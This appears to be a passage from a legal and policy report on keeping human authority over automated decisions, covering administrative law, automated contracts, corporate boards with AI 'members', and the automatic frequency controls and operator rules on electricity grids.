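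The Sixth Circuit upheld the statute. It noted that an administrative law judge, and possibly the FTC, can review every sanction, and that the FTC could write rules that narrow the Authority's investigations or require the FTC's permission before any enforcement. The two courts also differed over how much the challengers had to prove. The Sixth Circuit required them to show that no application of the statute could be valid, which is very hard to do. Petitions from parties in both cases were pending at the Supreme Court in early September 2026. A ruling could also affect other supervised private bodies, such as the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the power grid.

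The same disagreement would arise if a program issued fines for a private contractor. Under the Fifth Circuit's approach, a right to appeal to an official would not make the scheme lawful if people had to pay first and no official could stop a charge. The Sixth Circuit's approach might allow the scheme if the agency reviewed sanctions and could tighten the rules whenever it chose, even if it never tightened them. The timing of review matters more under both approaches than it did in *Consumers' Research*, where nothing took effect without approval.

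### Rules written for automation

Some countries limit automated decisions directly instead of extending older legal doctrines to cover them. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is freedom to choose the outcome, and a margin of assessment is freedom to judge whether a vague term, such as "suitable", fits the facts.

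For example, a German housing office could let a program refuse a subsidy to every household above a fixed income, if a law allowed the automation. But if the rules left it to the office to decide which households deserve an exception, the program could not make that decision alone. Section 35a covers only full automation, so it doesn't apply if a program recommends refusing the exception and an official confirms with a click, however little time the official spends. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, also depends on what counts as full automation.

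In France, public authorities may base some individual decisions solely on an algorithm, but not one that can revise its own rules without the control and validation of the person responsible for the system. The Constitutional Council set this limit in decision 2018-765 DC, when it reviewed the law allowing such decisions. It upheld the law partly because the authority had to tell people that it had used an algorithm, and because they could ask for an official to reconsider the result. The Council ruled out self-revising algorithms because whoever is responsible for the system must control it well enough to explain, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it handled a person's case.

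The French test addresses a problem that the German one does not. An official who approves a program in January has not approved the rules it has learned by June. Freezing the program would solve this problem, but a frozen program can still be too complicated to explain. The duty to explain would then be the stricter of the two requirements.

Canada's federal government requires more human involvement in decisions that are likely to do more harm. Under the Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department completes an impact assessment before it uses a system, and the score places the system at one of four levels. Level I covers decisions with little or no effect, and any effect is usually brief and reversible. Level IV covers decisions with very serious effects that may be permanent. At Levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels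 III and IV, people must be able to intervene during the process, and a person must make the final decision.

| | What decides whether full automation is allowed | A gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Legal permission, and no discretion or margin of assessment | An official may confirm recommendations without reading them |
| France | Control of the algorithm, and ability to explain its result | An explanation may come only after the harm |
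| Canada | The level of impact on people | The department assesses its own system |

Canada would treat the housing office's two tasks differently from Germany. Refusing a subsidy under a fixed income limit involves no discretion, so Germany could allow automation. But a family might lose its home after a refusal, and in Canada a federal program with that effect could be classified as Level III, where a person has to make the final decision. An official's signature might add little if the rule leaves no choice, but the official could still notice that the program had counted a one-off payment as monthly income.

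### Who answers for an AI "minister"

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a new cabinet that included an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement. He promised that Diella would free public tenders from corruption. Under *Carltona*, officials can act for a minister because the minister answers to Parliament. A program can't be held to account in this way because it has no office to lose and bears no legal liability. The president's decree on the new government addressed this by making Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister".

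In law, Diella looked more like a tool for which the prime minister was accountable than like a minister. A company that lost a tender would presumably have to challenge the public body that awarded the contract. It is harder to tell who would have the real authority. If officials accepted Diella's ranking of the bids, whoever wrote the scoring criteria and maintained the software would have a large say in who won, and the title of minister might draw attention away from them.

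### Whether lawful automation undermines the agency

Two pairs of American scholars disagree about how much a government that stays within the rules should worry about automating its decisions. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, find no intrinsic legal barrier to official use of AI in the United States, even where a program replaces human judgment. They compare programs with the officials who now do the work, who get tired, discriminate, disagree with one another, and decide similar claims for disability benefits in markedly different ways. One study they cite estimated that an algorithm for bail decisions could have cut jailing by up to 42% with no rise in crime. Another estimated that environmental regulators could find up to 600% more violators if an algorithm chose which sites to inspect. An agency's own results might be worse than these estimates.

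Coglianese and Lai consider two non-delegation rules. Under the first, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its use of delegated power, but courts have accepted phrases as vague as "public interest, convenience, and necessity". Coglianese and Lai argue that a machine-learning system easily meets this test, because it can't work unless somebody states its goal with mathematical precision. The second rule covers delegation to private parties, and they think its main purpose is to prevent corruption. In their view, an algorithm poses no such risk because it has no interests of its own, as long as the people who operate it act responsibly under active public oversight.

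Both steps have weaknesses. A precise goal may not be the goal that Congress chose. If a statute tells an agency to meet disabled people's needs, and the program minimises the error in predicting how many hours of care people received in the past, somebody has replaced the statute's goal, perhaps a programmer unknown to voters and legislators. The program's vendor can also act out of greed, even though the program can't. The argument therefore depends mostly on the condition of active oversight, and *Consumers' Research* suggests that the private non-delegation rule wouldn't always enforce that condition.

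*The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) begins with a case in which oversight failed. In 2016 Arkansas stopped sending nurses to assess how much home care disabled residents needed and used an algorithm instead. The algorithm reduced one amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Some severely disabled people spent hours without access to food, a toilet or medicine. In court, officials admitted they didn't know how the system worked. They and their partners also conceded that they had missed the errors and often lacked the expertise to find them. A federal court ordered the agency to stop using the system.

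Most critics of such systems want to restore the safeguards people had before, such as reasons and a hearing. Calo and Citron also question whether automation leaves a reason to have agencies. The US Constitution doesn't mention agencies, and their usual defence is that the world is too complicated for legislators, who need experts able to adapt to new conditions. Calo and Citron argue that an agency gives up both the expertise and the flexibility when it buys a system it doesn't understand. They ask why a Congress in favour of automation wouldn't then contract with software companies directly.

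They still want agencies to use technology, and recommend systems that add to an agency's expertise, such as models that help it plan. They acknowledge that most of their examples come from state agencies, while their theory concerns federal ones. In a survey they cite, federal agencies had built 53% of their AI applications themselves, so many of these agencies may understand their systems better than Arkansas did.

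Coglianese and Lai could accept nearly all of this about Arkansas and still defend automation, since they ask agencies to use AI only where it is likely to do better than the existing process. They would disagree with Calo and Citron about a system that works well but that nobody at the agency can explain. If such a system found polluting factories far more reliably than inspectors do, Coglianese and Lai's comparison with human performance would support using it, but Calo and Citron would object that the agency was still losing the knowledge that justified giving it the power.

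Relying on performance alone is weak in practice because someone has to measure performance and notice when it falls, which takes staff who know what a good inspection or a proper care assessment looks like. Arkansas kept the legal power to overrule its program throughout, but the people whose care the program had cut were the ones who uncovered the errors.

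## Private law: who owns, who is bound and who must direct

Private owners seldom need statutory permission to automate, so private law mostly deals with the consequences. It determines who owns the assets, who must honour the contracts the software makes, and which people must still direct a company that relies on the software.

### Software as its user's tool

Only a person in the legal sense can own a flat or a bank balance. Human beings, companies and governments all count as persons because they can hold rights and owe debts. A program can do neither, so a deed naming one as the buyer of a flat would have no legal buyer.

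Software can't be a legal agent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which summarizes US common law on the subject, at present classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them (section 1.04, comment e). DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* compares an "electronic agent" to a typewriter, calculator or fax machine. If it malfunctions in a way nobody foresaw, its user is in the same legal position as the user of any other faulty tool. DeMott rejects a comparison between software and an employee on a "frolic" of his own, whose employer can sometimes avoid paying for the harm he causes.

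An owner can therefore have less protection against her software than against her staff. When a human agent exceeds his authority, an outsider can hold the principal to the deal only by showing that she did something to make the authority look real. DeMott describes a man who ordered scrap railcars by email and paid with a cheque for about $116,000 that bounced. The seller sued a company that had given the buyer an email address at its domain. The court rejected the claim, because otherwise even a night watchman with a company address could commit the company to the same contracts as its president. A landlord whose purchasing program orders ten boilers by mistake would find that defence hard to use, because the program is her tool and there is no separate agent whose authority she could dispute.

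A limit that outsiders can't see may not protect her either. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), which DeMott also discusses, a record company had authorised its agent to promise singers payment only out of what their recitals earned. He hired them on the usual unconditional terms, and the court held the company to those terms because the singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual restriction. A plumber likewise can't see a $500 limit in the settings of a repairs program.

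Human agents also owe their principals loyalty. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that computer scientists have good methods for making an AI agent do what its user wants and no more, but have neglected loyalty and the position of third parties, both central to the law of agency. If a landlord's program steers repairs to its vendor's business partners, the program breaches no duty of its own, and the landlord has to look for a remedy in her contract with the vendor.

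### Contracts that nobody read

American legislators wrote rules for automated contracts long before AI agents could make purchases. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute. Its section 14, which appears in Minnesota Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, lets two programs form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A person and a program can also form a contract if the person takes an action, such as clicking "buy", that she is free to refuse and has reason to know will complete the deal. Ordinary contract law governs the terms, so a party can still plead fraud or mistake.

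In July 2024, UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, adopted similar rules in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025), which has no force until a country enacts it. Under Article 7, the parties to a contract may agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to whoever used the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. The drafters avoided the word "autonomous" because it could imply that a system has a will of its own.

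It isn't always obvious who the user is, for example when a landlord rents software that the vendor hosts and updates. Under the guide to the Model Law, the user is the person with the strongest link to the action, taking into account who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. For a lease on one of the 200 flats, that would almost certainly be the landlord. She might then have a claim against the vendor, but the Model Law doesn't cover such claims.

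Under Article 8, which countries may leave out, the other party can't rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that she didn't expect it. If a landlord's software offers a $2,000-a-month flat for $20, an applicant who accepts probably can't hold the landlord to the offer, but he can if the price is $1,900. The parties can agree otherwise, so a platform's terms could remove this protection.

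### Trades at 250 times the market rate

*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a Singapore Court of Appeal case that arose from thirteen cryptocurrency trades, shows how hard it can be to undo an automated contract. Quoine ran a trading platform and made about 98% of the market-making trades on it, which come from standing offers to buy and sell that keep a market active. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own quoting program to match. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders to exchange ether for bitcoin.

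Over the next six days the existing orders dwindled. The platform's software used those orders to calculate whether traders could repay their loans, and on 19 April it classified two traders who had borrowed ether as no longer able to repay. It then bought ether on their behalf at the best available price, without contacting them first.

The best remaining price came from B2C2, a trading firm. B2C2's program needed at least one price to work from, so its designer, Maxime Boonen, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether in case the platform had too few orders. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. At the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, the ether was worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine discovered the trades the next day and reversed them, and B2C2 sued.

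Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible". A risk statement on its website warned that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that it had no contractual right to do so. Quoine also argued that the trades were void because the two traders had made a mistake about the price. That defence usually depends on whether the other side knew of the mistake, and nobody at B2C2 had known about the trades.

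The majority looked instead at what the programmer, Boonen, knew. Both sides' programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so their actions followed from choices people had made earlier. The judges asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he had meant to profit from that. They accepted the trial judge's finding that he had mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 against unexpected events. He had earlier cut the fallback from 50 bitcoin to 10. The majority also thought the two traders had been mistaken about how the platform would behave, not about the terms of the contract.

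Anything Boonen learned before the trades would also have counted. This puts a firm that monitors its program overnight at a disadvantage, because it may notice a customer's mistake and lose the right to profit from it, while a firm with nobody on duty wouldn't notice. The court treats deliberately ignoring the obvious as knowledge, but leaving a program unattended overnight probably wouldn't qualify.

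The majority refused to add a right to review the trades after they were made. The parties had chosen to trade through programs and, in the judges' words, "not to bargain for a right to review, confirm or invalidate" the result. Quoine was able to reverse the trades, and did so within a day, but had no right to. By contrast, the reviewer in Aghion and Tirole's model has the right but lacks the information to use it well.

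Lord Mance dissented. He called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Boonen had given an answer the next morning, in an email with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Mance would have reversed the trades, while leaving courts free to protect an innocent third party who had since bought the bitcoin. His approach would protect careless owners from their mistakes even if they hadn't negotiated that protection. But it would also make traders less certain that a completed deal was final, when they may already have made other deals relying on it.

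It is unclear how the majority's test would work for software that learns. A programmer who wrote in a price of 10 bitcoin can explain why, but the designer of a system that calculated its own prices may have had no view on any of them. UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to establish a user's state of mind but left the question to judges. An owner who wants to be able to cancel an absurd transaction would do better to include that right in the terms of trade, and to set a price limit that blocks the transaction in the first place.

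### What a board can hand over

A company can own flats and be a party to contracts, but it needs people to direct it. Section 141(b) of Delaware's General Corporation Law requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human. Section 155 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one human director and lets other companies fill the remaining seats. A program can't fill them, because it isn't a legal person.

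Directors may delegate most of the work to staff, contractors or software, but they keep a duty to supervise, which Delaware enforces only against serious neglect. Since *Caremark* (1996), directors there have risked liability if, in bad faith, they set up no system for reporting major risks to the board or ignored the warnings it produced. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's claim proceed against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it.

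English law requires directors to understand more about what they delegate than Delaware law does. In *Re Barings plc (No 5)* (1999), which concerned directors of a bank ruined by one trader's hidden losses, the High Court held that directors who delegate must keep supervising and must know enough about the business to do so. Suppose a landlord's board gets a monthly report on its pricing software, but no director can say why rents rose by 6%. The report might be enough to defeat a claim in Delaware, but an English court could ask whether anyone on the board understood it.

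Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, has gone further than delegation, at least in its publicity. Its *First in the Region* (2025) presents an AI system called SKAI as an independent board member "with voting rights". SKAI analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008, and the fund's report on digitalisation says it has taken part in six board meetings. KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), a stock exchange notice, counts "eight people" on the board. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists seven people and SKAI, so the exchange appears to have counted the software as a person.

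SKAI can give the board analysis and a recorded opinion whatever its legal status. Its vote would have legal effect only if Kazakh company law accepted a director who isn't human, and an announcement can't change the law. If four of the seven people on the board voted for a motion, and the other three and SKAI voted against it, the motion would pass under Delaware's rule because SKAI's vote wouldn't count. If the vote were valid, the board would be tied. As with Albania's AI "minister", the people around SKAI would have to answer for the result.

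According to the exchange's notice, the fund's sole shareholder elects board members. The shareholder could presumably remove the software too, and as long as it can use that power, SKAI's seat reduces its control less than the seat's title suggests. But if the other seven directors mostly adopt SKAI's analysis, the software could have real authority even if its vote is never counted.

### Companies without members and code without owners

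Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has proposed a way for software to gain much of what legal personhood offers. A person forms a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members, and writes an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a program determines. The founder transfers assets to the company and resigns as its only member. The company is a legal person and still owns the assets, but the program directs it and no human owner is left to overrule the program.

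The plan depends on how courts read state company statutes. Under many of them, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern argues that under some statutes the operating agreement can override that rule. Matthew Scherer, another American lawyer, rejects this reading. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, accepts that companies run by algorithms are possible but considers them dangerous, partly because criminals could use them. If Bayern is right, the plan gets around the requirement for a legal person without making software an owner, but it also removes the only party who could withdraw the delegation.

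Wyoming allows a more limited arrangement. Its 2021 statute on decentralised autonomous organisations lets an LLC use smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain, to manage its affairs. An algorithmically managed organisation may form under the statute only if its smart contracts can be updated, modified or otherwise upgraded. Errors can therefore be corrected, though not necessarily quickly. When a faulty update made the lending program Compound pay out tokens by mistake in 2021, the fix could not take effect until after days of voting.

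In *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled for six users who had challenged US sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. The Treasury had imposed the sanctions under a statute that covers foreign "property". Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024) explains that the service used both changeable and unchangeable smart contracts, and that the six users relied on the unchangeable ones. The court reasoned that property must be capable of being owned. 600 Camp's summary of the ruling, *What is “property”?* (2024), says that nobody could own or control these contracts, including the people who created them.

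Grossman and Hart's definition of ownership leads to a similar result. If ownership is the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open, code that nobody can alter or remove gives an owner nothing to decide. However, the ruling interprets one sanctions statute and doesn't release the people who use such code from their other obligations. A landlord who ran her tenants' deposits through an unchangeable contract would still owe them the money even if the code sent it to the wrong place, and she would have no way to correct the error.

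Some American legislators want to rule out AI personhood explicitly. A Utah statute of 2024 forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, bodies of water, plants and nonhuman animals, among others. Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in September 2025, would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient, denying them legal personhood, and barring them from owning property or serving as a company's director or manager.

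Such laws change little for now, because American common law already treats software as a tool. Their main effect would be to stop a judge in Utah from later deciding that a more capable system had become a person. They also don't ensure that a human owner keeps control. A company could comply with all of these prohibitions while its human director signs whatever its software proposes.

### Terms that keep the last word with the owner

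An owner can settle by contract much of what the law leaves open. UNCITRAL encourages businesses to agree in advance on who answers for a system's actions and who bears the risk of unexpected ones. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) sets out standard terms for automated contracts between businesses, but the May 2026 version was a working draft that the European Law Institute had not approved.

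For the 200 flats, the landlord's agreement with her software vendor might include these terms:

| Term | What it could provide | The risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A list of permitted actions; everything else needs the manager's consent | The vendor adds a function and the software starts using it |
| Spending caps | $500 per order and $15,000 a month, which only the owner can raise | Small orders add up, or the vendor raises the cap |
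| Audit | Access to a log of every action, override and change of settings | The owner can't find out why a payment went wrong |
| Termination | A right to suspend the software at once, even if fees run until the notice period ends | The software keeps acting during the notice period |
| Data return | Leases, payment records and repair histories in a usable format within seven days | A new manager doesn't know who has paid |
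| Step-in rights | A right for the owner or a named firm to take over the work if the vendor fails | Repairs stop while the parties argue |

These terms bind the vendor, but not tenants or suppliers. If the software orders a $3,000 boiler despite the $500 cap, the landlord may have to pay the supplier and then claim the money from the vendor. She can reduce that risk by telling regular suppliers that any order above $500 needs the manager's signature, since a supplier who knows of the limit can't easily claim to have relied on the order. Whether the bank must refund a payment outside the mandate depends on payment law and her contract with the bank.

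A landlord who wants the right to cancel a rent that the software offered by mistake has to reserve it in the offer or the lease, because a promise from the vendor doesn't bind the tenant. The right should end at a stated time, such as 24 hours after acceptance, because until then the tenant can't safely give notice on their old flat.

Data return and step-in rights matter most when a vendor goes bankrupt, and a bankrupt vendor may have no staff left to hand anything over. Weekly copies of the data, stored outside the vendor's control, protect better than a promise to return it later. The step-in right also requires someone who knows how to do the work. A landlord could test this by switching the software off for one day every few months and having the manager set rents, order repairs and pay suppliers from the latest copy.

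## Electricity grids: automatic control under human authority

People are too slow for most of the work of balancing an electricity grid, so grid operators can't switch off their automated systems for a day and work by hand, as a landlord can with rent-pricing software. Power plants must match customers' electricity use almost exactly from one second to the next. If they produce too little, generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal level, which is 60 hertz (Hz) in North America. A large enough drop can black out a whole region.

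NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021) compares a grid's frequency to the water level in a tank, which pumps must keep within tight limits. Utilities have let machines do much of the work of controlling frequency for decades. They keep their authority by deciding in advance how the machines will act and by giving people in the control room the right to step in.

### What runs without approval

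Suppose a short circuit disconnects a large power plant. A protective relay detects the fault and opens a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second. The frequency then starts to fall across the whole interconnection, a group of linked grids that share one frequency. The heavy rotating parts of the remaining generators slow the fall by giving up some of their stored energy. Within seconds, devices called governors, which measure the local frequency, raise the output of other plants without outside instructions.

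Engineers choose beforehand how strongly each governor reacts. With a typical setting, known as 5% droop, a frequency deviation of 5%, or 3 Hz, would change a generator's output by its full capacity. If the frequency drops by 0.1 Hz, a 600-megawatt generator with spare capacity adds about 20 megawatts (MW). Governors stop the fall, but slower controls are needed to bring the frequency back to 60 Hz.

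If the governors can't stop the fall, other relays start disconnecting customers when the frequency reaches a preset value, which engineers call load shedding. Some customers have agreed by contract to lose power in such cases. NERC describes cutting off those who haven't as a safety net for severe disturbances. The relays may act within a fraction of a second, so the operator on duty has no time to spare a hospital. The hospital has to be exempted before the emergency.

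Two slower programs help restore the balance. Automatic generation control sends signals to selected power plants every few seconds. In regions with an electricity market, a dispatch program also calculates a new output level for each plant, usually every five minutes. It does this by choosing the cheapest offers that the power lines can carry.

| Control | Typical speed | What people decide beforehand | What an operator can still do |
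|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | Fractions of a second | Which conditions open a breaker | Close the breaker afterwards |
| Governors | Seconds | How strongly each plant responds | Order a plant to change its output |
| Automatic load shedding | Fractions of a second to seconds | The trigger frequency and the customers on the list | Reconnect customers afterwards |
| Generation control | A new signal every few seconds | The schedule, the plants that take part and the target | Suspend it and set output by hand |
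| Market dispatch | Minutes | The market rules and the limits on power lines | Override the program's instruction to a plant |

All of these controls act within preset limits, and only the slower ones leave operators time to override them. Requiring prior approval would be impractical even for generation control. If the program sends a signal every four seconds, an operator would have to approve 10,800 signals in a twelve-hour shift.

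### How the program decides to raise output

A balancing authority is the organisation that keeps supply and demand equal within one area. In Texas and Quebec, a single authority covers the whole interconnection and has to control only the frequency. Elsewhere, an authority must also keep its exchange of power with its neighbours on schedule. Its control program combines the two errors into one number, the area control error (ACE), in megawatts:

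ACE = (NI_A − NI_S) − 10B(F_A − F_S)

NI_A is the actual net interchange, the power flowing out of the area minus the power flowing in, and NI_S is the scheduled net interchange. F_A and F_S are the actual and scheduled frequency. B, the frequency bias, determines how much the area must help when the frequency differs from the schedule. It is a negative number of megawatts per 0.1 Hz, and the 10 converts it to megawatts per hertz. The full formula also corrects for meter errors.

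Suppose an area's net interchange is 100 MW short of its schedule, its bias is −50 MW per 0.1 Hz, and the frequency is 0.02 Hz low. Then

ACE = −100 − 10 × (−50) × (−0.02) = −100 − 10 = −110 MW.

The area is 100 MW short of its schedule and must supply another 10 MW to support the interconnection's frequency, so the program signals power plants to raise their output.

An area may need to generate more even when a high frequency shows that the interconnection as a whole has too much generation. In an example from NERC, an area with the same bias has bought 300 MW but is drawing 310 MW, while the frequency is slightly high at 60.01 Hz. The area would need to generate 10 MW more to stop taking too much from its neighbours, but 5 MW less to help lower the frequency. Its ACE is therefore −10 + 5 = −5 MW, so it should generate 5 MW more.

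People choose nearly everything in this formula except the measurements. They arrange the schedule and set the bias. In some regions they can also have the program aim at a modified ACE, for example to return energy that the area took from its neighbours earlier. They also decide how much error to tolerate. NERC sees no need to hold ACE at zero, and a utility might leave a 5 MW error uncorrected if it is meeting its performance standards.

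Bad measurements can hide a problem from an operator who has the authority to intervene. If a faulty meter on the line to a neighbouring area hid the 100 MW shortfall, the program would calculate an ACE of −10 MW and leave the neighbour to supply the rest. The neighbour's program reads the same meter, so it wouldn't reveal the error either. NERC expects utilities to compare these instant readings with those from more accurate hourly meters, which should catch the fault, though perhaps not for an hour.

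Regulators have sometimes made automation compulsory. WECC's *Automatic Generation Control*, from the regional body for western North America, contains an older version of NERC's standard on the subject. That version required balancing authorities to run generation control continuously unless doing so harmed the reliability of the interconnection. If the program stopped working, they had to adjust generation manually. Under these rules, an operator couldn't switch the program off on a normal day just because she trusted her own judgment more.

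### Who can give an order

Section 215 of the Federal Power Act is the legal basis for NERC's standards in the United States. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, which NERC submitted to the Department of Energy in April 2024, explains that NERC, a private nonprofit, writes and enforces the standards and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. More than 1,800 registered organisations keep evidence of compliance with over 100 standards. NERC needs approval even for small changes. In a February notice, FERC (2026) listed a request from NERC to approve its definition of a single term, "distributed energy resource", along with several standards.

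NERC's *Transmission Operations* standard gives control rooms much of their authority. It requires each balancing authority, and each transmission operator in charge of high-voltage lines, to keep its area reliable by acting directly or by issuing Operating Instructions. Power plant operators and local distributors must comply unless the action is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. If they can't comply, they must tell whoever issued the instruction. An operator can use such an instruction to make a distributor cut off customers before the automatic relays do.

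Reliability coordinators oversee wider regions and have what FERC calls the "highest level of authority" over reliable operation. A standard in NERC's *Proposed Reliability Standards and Definitions* requires them, too, to act directly or by issuing instructions. NERC's glossary defines an Operating Instruction as a command by operating personnel. So if a program recommends shutting down a line, these standards don't require other companies to obey until a person gives the order.

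The person must also be qualified. NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* requires certified system operators in real-time positions that control the bulk grid. A trainee may do the work under direct supervision, but the certified operator at that position has "ultimate responsibility" for it, according to NERC. Alberta will also require certified people when the next version of its own standard, *Operating Personnel Credentials* from the province's grid operator, AESO, takes effect in July 2029.

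These rules require a human operator but don't specify how much judgment she must exercise. A utility would seem to comply with the certification rule even if its certified operator accepted everything a program proposed. Logs and voice recordings can prove to inspectors that the operator gave an instruction, but they don't show whether she understood the situation or was reading from a screen.

Several duties in *Transmission Operations* make it more likely that system operators understand the state of the grid. Each transmission operator must ensure that its system is assessed at least every 30 minutes. Utilities must let their system operators approve planned outages of monitoring and control equipment, so the computer department can't take an alarm system down for maintenance without their approval. Control centres must also have backup routes for their data, test them at least every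 90 days and start restoring a failed one within two hours.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, these duties make it more likely that the person with formal authority is informed, but they can't guarantee it. Before the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, operators in Ohio didn't know that their alarm system had failed.

### Learning software in the control room

NERC said in a November 2024 white paper that the operator should have "the final input" when a control room uses AI. Unlike a standard, a white paper doesn't bind utilities.

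Seven months earlier, NERC had been more willing to hand operators' work to AI. In comments to the Department of Energy, it suggested that AI could adapt the settings of protection systems, so that people would no longer have to change them, and could let less experienced operators do the tasks of senior ones. Both suggestions could weaken the operator's final input, though NERC called its list of possible uses preliminary and drew partly on a 2016 slide presentation and some AI-generated information.

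People control a protective relay only through its settings, because it acts too quickly for anyone to veto. If a program changes the settings during the day, people control only the range of changes it may make. A utility could keep most of its authority by approving a list of tested settings and letting the program choose among them. If the program could create new settings, an engineer might learn of one only after the relay had used it to disconnect a line. France's limit on self-revising algorithms in public decisions addresses a similar problem.

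Experience matters for similar reasons. An operator with one year in the job who relies on software to do a senior colleague's work may be authorized to reject its advice without knowing enough to judge it. However, NERC also warns that utilities are competing for too few skilled workers. If a utility can't hire a senior operator, its only realistic choice may be whether to give a junior one good software.

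Grid companies' published accounts mostly describe using machine learning to advise operators. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electric load. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two current uses of machine learning. One forecasts the charge of batteries and the demand of large flexible customers, and the other detects unusual prices. For real-time operations, ERCOT describes systems that would give operators information and recommendations. But it also expects "AI-driven automation" to reduce manual errors and improve real-time control, so it may want these systems to do more than advise.

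Walton (2026), in *Machine Learning Curves*, reports that ERCOT is also working on machine learning with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The project could improve planning for new grid connections, a task that leaves more time for human review than real-time control does. PJM, which runs the grid in all or parts of thirteen eastern and midwestern states, has also experimented with AI. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concludes that AI's potential "will not be fully realized overnight".

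ERCOT warns that power system experts may hesitate to trust recommendations they can't understand, and it reviews several methods for explaining them. A counterfactual explanation, for example, describes what change in the inputs would have changed the result. An operator might learn that the program would not have recommended starting another plant if one temperature reading had been two degrees higher, and she could then check that thermometer. Such explanations are useful only if she has time to read them, and she may not during a storm.

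Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory are working with Amazon Web Services to test AI tools for grid operators in the laboratory's own operating centre. The tools combine pattern recognition with knowledge of physics, partly because language models can invent answers. According to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*, one researcher wants to "augment human oversight" without giving operators too much information. The tools would help operators sort information during a hurricane, wildfire or cyberattack.

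Sorting information can also shape a decision. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory argues that uncertainty about demand, generation and weather creates billions of possible scenarios, of which operators analyse only a few. POWER Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports his claim that AI can speed up this analysis up to a thousandfold. He spoke at a summit for the Genesis Mission, the US Department of Energy programme that announced funding for grid projects like his. If a program examined a million scenarios and showed an operator the five it ranked as most dangerous, she would see more than she does today, but she couldn't check whether it had wrongly left one out. No rule like the one in *Davis*, the Australian visa case, seems to stop a utility from letting software filter scenarios.

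Genesis also includes a project that may go beyond advice. The Electric Power Research Institute won an award for a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" for distribution systems, the local networks that bring power to homes. It is unclear from the name whether a person would have to approve the engine's actions.

In closed-loop control, a program acts on its own measurements with no person in between. AI already does this in some commercial and industrial buildings. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes two applications, one that automatically adjusts heating and cooling and one that shifts electricity use to cheaper times of day. RAND modelled both for a bitterly cold week in Europe. In the model, the heating and cooling application more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. Shifting electricity use had little effect on prices but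 improved reserves and reduced sharp swings in demand. The benefits could be smaller on a mild day, because the week was chosen for the strain on the grid.

A building's owner can presumably switch such a program off, but the grid operator usually can't. The operator sees only the combined demand from thousands of buildings. If they all respond to the same low price, demand could rise sharply when the price falls, even though each owner made a sensible choice.

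RAND also ran thousands of simulations in which the grid's overall performance began to decline as more operators used AI. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to interpret and respond to these unexpected choices. Each operator in such a grid might have full authority over her own area and still lose some control over what happened there. Real operators can telephone one another and agree on rules, so the effect may be weaker outside a simulation.

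A utility can also come to depend on AI that makes no decisions, for example if its staff can no longer make forecasts without it. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York has examined utilities' use of AI and cited the risk of a "growing dependency".

### Data centres and the limits of an order

Much of NERC's recent AI-related work concerns data centres' electricity use. In May 2026 it published a guideline on large new customers. According to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026), NERC has seen such customers reduce their demand, or cause rapid oscillations, within seconds, leaving system operators "little to no room" to respond.

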